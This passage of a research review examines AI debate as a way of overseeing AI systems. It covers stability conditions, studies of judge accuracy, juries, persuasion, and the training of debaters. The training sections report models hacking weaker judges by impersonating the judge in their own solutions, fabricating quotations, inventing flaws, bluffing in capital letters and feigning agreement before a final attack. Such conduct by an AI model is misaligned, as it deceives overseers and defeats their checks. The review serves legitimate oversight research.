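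Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain positive payoff if she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable enough. They also prove that, against any strategy that often gives wrong answers, Bob has a reply that lowers Alice's average payoff and needs only moderately more computing power than she has. So if Alice chooses her best strategy knowing that Bob will adapt to it, she answers almost all questions correctly.

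"Moderately more" is only accurate if Alice uses few claims at each step, because the bound on Bob's work grows at least eightfold with every extra claim. The proof also shows that Bob has a good strategy but gives no practical way to find it. Its procedure uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate is supposed to help, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The paper reports no experiments on whether it can.

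The stability condition, like the one in the protocol by Li and colleagues, rules out arguments that are too sensitive to errors. If each step has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing, where $\rho$ is a fixed number, preferably small. To see why this is necessary, suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, and it fails if any one of them is wrong. A dishonest Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right and that exactly one is wrong. This lets him reject a true conclusion while being off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any of them. If $\rho$ were 4, he would have to be off by at least 25 points on some step to reject the conclusion.

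An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat a false answer without stability. The protocol therefore protects against obfuscated arguments by rejecting them along with honest arguments that aren't stable enough, which leaves the original problem of telling the two apart unsolved.

Alice can sometimes make her argument more stable. In software, she could supply many tests, so her case doesn't depend on any single one. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write them in a form that a computer can check. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find.

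### Short falsehoods and long refutations

Sometimes both debaters know exactly what is wrong with a claim, but explaining it takes much longer than making the claim. For example, a simple argument for a minimum wage is that many people work hard and can barely live on their pay, so the law should guarantee them a fair wage. An opponent who thinks this would put some of them out of work has to explain how supply and demand set wages, and then show that the explanation applies to these jobs. Economists disagree about how often it does. But even if the opponent were right, the full reply might be as long as a short textbook, and most of the audience would stop listening before the end.

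A long, detailed argument is also easier to attack than a short, simple one. Suppose the honest debater needs 50 claims, and each independently has a 2% chance of looking wrong to the judge. The chance that at least one looks wrong is then 64%, and a competent opponent will steer the debate towards that claim.

The main reply is that a debate can skip most of the background material, because the debaters only have to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reviewer and a programmer debating a large change to a computer program. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the programmer traces through the function to show that the value is correct. The reviewer then disputes one step, which relies on a library (code that someone else wrote). The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that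 the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

Debaters can't always narrow a dispute so neatly. The two sides in the wage debate might narrow theirs to whether employers in a particular town cut jobs after an increase, which the judge could look up. But the answer settles the debate only if the town is a fair test, and she may need to read much of the textbook to decide whether it is.

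The reviewer could also find the weak step quickly because the programmer had written out his reasoning. A slogan has no steps to dispute, so the rules have to require its defender to give some. Barnes and colleagues normally required both debaters to support their position with two to four claims in each round. Under that rule, the campaigner would have to say, for example, what employers will do when wages rise, and his opponent could challenge that claim without first explaining economics in general.

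## Whether judges reach the right answer

How much a debate helps a judge depends on what the judge lacked beforehand. In the early experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judges hadn't. In later experiments, the judges could see everything the debaters saw, but they were worse at the task than the debaters or had already made up their minds. The debaters were people or ordinary language models, none of them trained on judges' verdicts.

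### Judges who haven't read the text

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in two papers that neither one turn nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard questions about a long text. Longer debates did better, including those run by Michael and colleagues, where judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges of debates answered 88% of similar questions correctly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of debate's potential in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

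Debate looks better when judges can't see the evidence themselves. Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story must decide whether a character betrayed her crew. The judge can only guess until a debater quotes the line in which she sends the ship's position to the enemy, but a good search engine could have found that line too. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds that the positive results tend to come from comparisons with consultants who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

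Finding evidence for the judge is still useful. Someone supervising a programming agent may not have time to read a log of several thousand steps, so it helps if a debater points to the step where the agent deleted the tests. But it is harder to help a judge who can read the whole log and still can't tell whether the work is good.

Kenton and colleagues tested judges with and without hidden texts. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they found that debate without hidden information was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

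### Judges who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who has all the evidence. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that counts an answer as correct only if every cell of a grid is right. A weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, another copy of the stronger model that was free to agree with the solution. In consultancy, there was no critic.

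They scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For one class of answers, say the wrong ones, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, $FP$ is the number of right answers it rejects, and $FN$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 score for wrong answers and the corresponding score for right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80% but its macro-F1 is only 44%. A judge that rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones has an accuracy of 84%, which looks like a small improvement, and a macro-F1 of 75%.

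| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
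| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

(The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be correct, and for the programming problems it comes from a sample of transcripts.)

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in the first row depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose and the gain fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and his co-authors treat this smaller figure as more reliable.

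Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five pairings, the debater could solve more problems than the judge, and the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them. But a model that solves fewer problems can be just as good at checking someone else's solution. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as the judge's when the judge saw only the proposed answer.

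The judge also had to check what the critic said. Suppose the critic objects that a program crashes when it receives an empty list. The judge can trace what the program does with that input, or it can simply side with whoever sounds more confident. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges did less checking of their own once there was a critic. Those pairings met neither condition and the other three met both, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings is a small number.

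In the three successful pairings, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 to within three points of the critic's own, so someone who already trusted the critic could have asked the critic directly. The judge matters when the critic can't be trusted, but these critics had not learned to win arguments by misleading anyone. When they erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing faults in right ones, so a judge who believed them rarely rejected good work. A critic with an incentive to invent faults would be a much harder test of the judge's checking.

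Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all of debate's benefit came from one independent critique, and that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, a judge shown only the proposed solution and each side's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate, so debate's advantage didn't come only from using more computing power.

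This result fits poorly with the 2018 account of debate, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute to a point the judge can settle. But a programming error often needs no narrowing, because one failing input proves the program wrong. A dispute about whether an experiment was well designed may need several exchanges to reach a point the judge can check. The study also measured only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

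### Judges who have already made up their minds

People who judge debates about health or technology usually already have opinions. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge answered before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite sources and take questions.

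| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's summary gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which makes it sound as if debate helped the sceptics much less. But these figures are debate's lead over consultancy. Debate added about seven points in both groups. The leads differ because a lone adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better. The lead among sceptics is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.2, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five by chance if the two formats worked equally well. (A caption in the paper marks the same gap as highly significant, in conflict with the text.)

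The main benefit of an opponent was to protect judges who were right from being talked out of their answer. A lone adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had been right. Mainstream judges in that position kept or returned to the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Overall, mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Debate did less to correct judges who were wrong. Among those who were confident and wrong at the start, 33.3% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, although this difference could easily be chance.

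Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much they knew. Rahman and his co-authors measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy judges did worse than someone who ignored the adviser and always claimed to be 50% sure, who would score 0.25.

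The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job and told it to adopt the backgrounds and COVID-19 views of the human participants. These model judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were supposed to persuade, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers also tested climate claims with model judges but not with people, so the human results cover only COVID-19, and people with strong views about the climate could react differently.

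Each person in that experiment judged several debates, so one might have influenced the next. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided this by showing each participant a single debate or consultancy. It divided 507 people among five conditions and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, a participant who thought that supersonic aircraft had never existed had to say whether American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research into them or restricted an existing market for them. About half the participants in each condition held a mistaken general belief of this kind.

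Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = .028). After consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no real change. This result favours debate, but the sample is small. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The 95% confidence interval around 57.6% is roughly 47% to 68%, so it isn't clear that these judges ended up better than chance. They also started ten points below the consultancy group. If some of them were guessing, guessing again would have moved the group's accuracy towards 50% even without the debate.

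Another group of judges also read debates, then discussed them with other judges. Between reading and discussion, the group's accuracy had risen from 52.0%, which is close to chance, to 63.0%. That rise isn't significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .118), but it makes luck a less likely explanation for the first result.

The data don't support the paper's further claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, with a corrected p-value of 1.0, the highest possible. The researchers point out that judges did about equally well whether the final question was the one debated or a related one, but the uncertainty on that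 difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of ten points.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Of all the judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident afterwards. Raising the threshold to 85% hardly improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the verdicts. A supervisor could use the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, if one is available.

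Model judges gained much less from debate than people did. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told models to adopt a right or a wrong general belief. With the wrong belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it.

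These results don't prove that models can't learn from debates. Most of the unprompted models probably knew the facts from their training data, so they had little left to learn. The models given a mistaken belief were told to answer from that point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and some may have prioritized the first instruction. A person who really believes that supersonic aircraft never existed has no instruction to keep believing it. Still, anyone who plans to replace human judges with cheaper models should test those models first, because results from human judges may not apply to them.

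### Juries and shared mistakes

If one judge makes too many mistakes, several judges can vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reanalysed the human verdicts as if small groups had voted on them. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. A second rule gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, so one judge who was 90% confident could outvote two who were 40% and 30% confident. With that rule, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

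These gains of nearly 20 points are partly an effect of voting, which exaggerates whatever tendency the voters have. A majority of three independent judges will be right 66% of the time if each judge is right 61% of the time, but only 43% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. Voting therefore lowered accuracy before the debate as well as raising it afterwards. For someone who just wants the right answer, the useful comparison is between the 65.3% reached by voting and the 61.3% that individual judges achieved. Discussing the debate didn't help the human groups, whose accuracy was 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after the discussion.

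Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct, gives a formula for how much the error of a vote varies:

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}\right].$$

Here $K$ is the number of judges, $\epsilon$ is each judge's error rate and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges cut the variance to a third if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about 87% if the correlation is 0.8. In practice, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, although the jury used three times as many model calls. The gain was small because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

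Mistakes that judges share are worse in a debate than in an ordinary exam, because a debater can look for them. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called for solutions to this problem, known as judge hacking, in a 2026 paper on debates that break questions into smaller ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. The post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda also identify such errors as a weak point of debate.

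A judge's average accuracy can mislead because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge gets 99% of small questions right and always makes the same mistakes on the other 1%. If a dishonest debater who knows the judge well can steer the debate towards any of 200 small questions, the chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong is 87%. If three judges vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that two of them get the same question wrong, for at least one of the 200, is only about 6%. If all three make the same mistakes, the chance is 87% again, and adding more judges of the same kind makes no difference.

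The experiments with model juries fit this argument reasonably well. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and outnumbered switched to it only 8.6% of the time. Discussion helped in panels that mixed several models, where outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. Because the mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, it isn't clear whether the models or the personas explain the difference. Making copies agree on an answer lowered accuracy in panels of three from 49.0% to 44.0%.

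Copies of one model can still be useful as a jury. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used panels of three copies of the same model to assess reasoning step by step. The verdicts they agreed on were much better than those of any copy working alone, mainly because the panels missed less. That makes sense if each copy overlooks different steps by chance, since one can point out what another missed. A panel wouldn't help with a mistake that all three copies make for the same reason, which is the kind a dishonest debater would look for.

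### Judges facing skilled persuaders

Even a careful judge may struggle against an unusually persuasive debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the United Kingdom said how much they agreed with a policy, chatted by text with one persuader and then answered again. The persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

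The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The debaters then spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI systems still moved agreement by 4.1 points more than they did. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

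The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better ($R^2 = 0.89$, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2 = 0.75$). People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

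These conversations can't show how often a judge would be wrong after a debate, because they involved a single adviser with no opponent and were about policies that may have no right answer. But they suggest that a person who relies on one persuasive AI system would have difficulty catching its errors, which fits what happened to the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 consultancies.

Persuasive skill could even help the judge if the opponent is also capable. In Khan's experiments, judges were more accurate when both debaters were better at persuading. However, those debaters were arguing about a text, where a good quotation can settle the question. A judge may have nothing as easy to check in a debate about whether a policy will work or whether an AI system is dangerous.

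If volume persuades regardless of accuracy, debates need limits on length. A word limit removes the advantage of quantity, as it did for the AI persuaders, but it also hurts an honest debater who needs three paragraphs to correct a one-line falsehood. Limiting the number of claims per turn, as Barnes and colleagues did, may work better, because the opponent can use more words to rebut a false claim than it took to make it. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of limit. A simple test would give the same debaters 100 words in one condition and three claims in the other, and count how often judges accept the wrong answer.

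## What training to win does to AI debaters

The debaters in those experiments had not been trained on a judge's verdicts. With enough training under the same judge, a model can learn which arguments persuade that judge, whether or not they are correct.

### How a verdict changes a model

In the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where one model plays both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, training went roughly like this:

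1. The training program picks a problem and decides whose turn to work on.
2. For Alice's turn, the model writes several solutions, each followed by one critique. For Bob's turn, it writes one solution and several different critiques of it.
3. The judge votes eight times on each solution and its critique. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of the votes she wins, and Bob's is $1 - r$.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the versions that earned more, and less likely to write those that earned less.
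5. The program moves on to another problem. The judge never changes.

Suppose Alice's solution is correct and Bob tries two critiques. The first confirms the solution, all eight votes go to Alice, and Bob earns nothing. The second raises a spurious objection about the wording of the problem, one vote switches to Bob, and he earns 0.125. Bob still loses the debate, but training will make the second critique more likely. True objections earn a higher reward than false ones only if the judge finds them more convincing.

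Both players also reason in private before they write for the judge, so Bob can work out that Alice is right and attack her solution anyway.

### What the model learned without an opponent

Kenton and his co-authors compared this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which Alice had no opponent and the judge graded her solution directly. RLAIF's main weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

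The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They wanted to imitate a developer who uses last year's model to supervise this year's. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

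Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write fake reviews of her own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 60% nearly all of them did. The judge's written verdicts shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice answers 128 because she assumes that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and gets typed first. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may type it after some of the others. Alice also writes that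 Bob "can't find flaws" and predicts an "easy win". The judge repeats her reasoning, including the mistaken assumption, and votes for her.

When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

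### What the critic added

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly the best result that could be expected. Bob closed about 45% of the gap to that result ($(74.7 - 72.6)/(77.3 - 72.6) \approx 0.45$). The two-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

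They think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak when Alice had an opponent. A method that is good for a while and then gets worse is hard to use safely without an answer key, because a developer would need the key to stop training at the best moment.

The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer. Kenton and his co-authors measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

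$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 79%, but its MCC is only 0.34. Without Bob this score fell steadily during training, which is how the researchers defined reward hacking.

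In one debate, Alice has to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She works out a lower limit for one quantity and substitutes it into her formula. Bob replies, in well under 100 words, that no numbers satisfying the problem's conditions reach that limit. The judge checks this, agrees and rules against Alice. Debate works here as its designers hoped, because Bob finds the one step that matters and the judge can check it.

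Kenton and his co-authors matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training to check for cycling, in which players forget how to beat tactics they no longer meet. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling. The test could have missed a slow cycle, because the opponents came from nearby points in training.

### Told to be honest, rewarded for winning

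The finding most relevant to good faith concerns Bob's instructions. His default prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". If Alice was right, he was supposed to confirm it. An alternative prompt told him to give the strongest possible evidence against her solution. If he couldn't find a mistake, he was to avoid suggesting that she was correct and tell the judge which part to check most carefully.

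Both versions of Bob ended up behaving the same way. In early training he often conceded, but he rarely did so later. Some of his critiques usefully pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Others were nitpicks, such as asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The nitpicks rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won a few, which is more than an honest concession earns.

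In one case, Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. Bob's critique began "Alice is wrong" and accused her of contradicting herself. The judge checked her algebra step by step and rejected the objection.

The evidence that the two prompts led to the same behaviour comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and only one of the four main debate runs seems to have used the alternative prompt. Still, the reward gives us reason to expect this result. A prompt affects how a model behaves at the start, but training then strengthens whatever behaviour wins votes.

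Bob refuses to concede even though he seems capable of recognizing when Alice is right. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the model for judging Alice's solutions accurately, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They then rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. It improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge was too hard to sway. This kind of reward also needs an answer key, so it can't be used for most of the tasks where developers would want debate.

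An alternative is to let Bob agree with Alice without losing. In preliminary experiments, training that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob. The paper gives few details about these experiments, so a better-designed reward for conceding might still work.

The converse experiment was more encouraging. The researchers told Alice to work out the correct answer in private and then hide a subtle mistake that would change it. At first Alice followed the instruction, but clumsily, sometimes revealing the plan with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as with the normal prompt.

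Alice also unlearned the instruction to be wrong when she trained without her opponent, Bob, so the correction came from the judge's votes. Once she has solved a problem, giving the right answer is usually the easier way to win. With a weaker judge and no Bob, unlearning the instruction took her about 20% of the training steps, and then she started hacking the judge.

The researchers also told Bob to mislead the weaker judge. Bob invented arithmetic errors and other flaws, and training did not correct this, because the judge believed the claims. Training stopped Bob from following the instruction to deceive only when following it lost votes.

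All this makes it hard to get debaters to argue in good faith by prompting them to. The results are also only an easy test of whether training can make a dishonest model honest, as Kenton and his co-authors say. A model told to deceive has no reason of its own to continue, so it might stop more easily than one that had learned to deceive its supervisors for some other purpose.

### Bluffs, capital letters and long critiques

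Debate's advantage depended partly on the judge doing its own mathematics. The researchers tested what would happen if it couldn't by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words.

This judge was easy to sway, and Bob relied mostly on bluffing. He fabricated quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold type and capital letters. Most of his valid criticisms were that Alice had copied something incorrectly.

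Giving Alice a rebuttal made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to what it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. But she also learned to use capital letters and to accuse Bob. Preliminary experiments found no advantage from a rebuttal with the stronger judge, because that judge's verdicts stayed reliable without one.

Some of these tactics should be easy to block. In the hidden-story experiments Julian Michael described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debaters could use certified quotes from the story, which the judge could rely on. A program could similarly check whether the words Bob attributes to Alice appear in her solution. That would stop fabricated quotations, but not a false claim that she had misunderstood the question.

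Length was a more general problem. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and his co-authors then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and added a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. They did not limit Alice's solutions. With the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

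The researchers think that with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players with limits like these. They also acknowledge a drawback of word limits. Bob, the critic, may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, just as an honest debater may need a long refutation to answer a short falsehood.

A word limit also doesn't improve the judge. It stops debaters from exploiting one weakness that the researchers happened to notice, and they could notice it because they had the correct answers. In a debate over the design of a safety experiment, they might not be able to tell whether a critic that won nearly every time was exploiting the judge's weaknesses or the experiments were all bad.

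### Why other experiments came out differently

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), reported the first debate training that made judges significantly more accurate. A 2023 project at Anthropic had tried this without a clear improvement. In the 2024 study, debaters argued over reading questions with two possible answers, and each debater had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The researchers trained them with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely.

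That study measured whether the judge chose the right answer after reading the debate, while the Google DeepMind study mainly measured whether Alice's own answers improved. A debater who must defend the wrong answer half the time can learn to argue better, but can't learn to choose the right answer, because it never gets to choose. A skilled debater can also contribute more when the judge hasn't read the story.

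Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh and spurious objections, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In debates with two rounds of criticism, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

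A debater who first concedes a point and then reluctantly reports a problem sounds more honest than one who attacks from the start. This tactic is a problem for any judge who looks for signs of good faith, because training will teach debaters to seem fair if judges reward it.

Training compares several attempts at the same problem, which probably explains why the solver kept improving even as the judge got worse. Suppose that, after heavy criticism, correct solutions win 15% of the votes and wrong ones win 5%. Both usually lose, but correct solutions still get more reward, so the model learns to produce them. The method stops working only if the judge no longer favours correct solutions at all, for example because the critic wins every vote.

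Whether this matters depends on what the debate is for. A developer who only wants a better problem-solver can discard the critic's speeches, since users will see only the solution. But someone who wants to read the debate and judge it for themselves would be worse off with a critic trained this way than with an untrained one.

The two mathematics experiments differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team had to weaken its model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words). If most solutions are already right, the critic has few real mistakes to find and can win only by inventing some. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems, more capable models and short critiques. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of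 them kept the judge reliable.

Generating many answers and keeping the ones that win is a cheaper way to study the same incentives than training a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. Generating the text cost about $500 per question.

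The method, known as best-of-$n$, picks the highest-scoring of $n$ random draws. If the solution with rank $k$ out of $N$ is better than $k - 1$ others, the chance of picking it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top-scoring one has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The researchers can select the most damaging critiques in the same way. If both sides selected perfectly, the result would be the solution that holds up best against its strongest critique.

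Suppose, for example, that a wrong but polished program scores 0.9 with the judge alone and 0.3 after the best critique, while a correct but clumsy program scores 0.7 and 0.6. Adding the critic makes selection favour the correct program instead of the wrong one.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, selecting solutions only to please the judge raised their win rate on programming problems and formal proofs but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect. The critic had less to correct on visual puzzles, where pleasing the judge had already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A rebuttal round helped further on the programs and puzzles but did harm on the proofs.

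However, selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. A critic that was only prompted was about as useful as one optimised to win. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, where a fixed critic did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. Kenton and his co-authors concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

Both results could be right. Selection treats every question separately and can only choose from what the model already writes. In training, Alice can learn on one problem what a fixed critic tends to miss and use that on the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference among the method's limitations and says its results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps. The main experiment also covered only 28 questions. The debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic would often list several nonexistent flaws before it found a real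 one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

Researchers have also begun to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

### Persuasion when nobody can object

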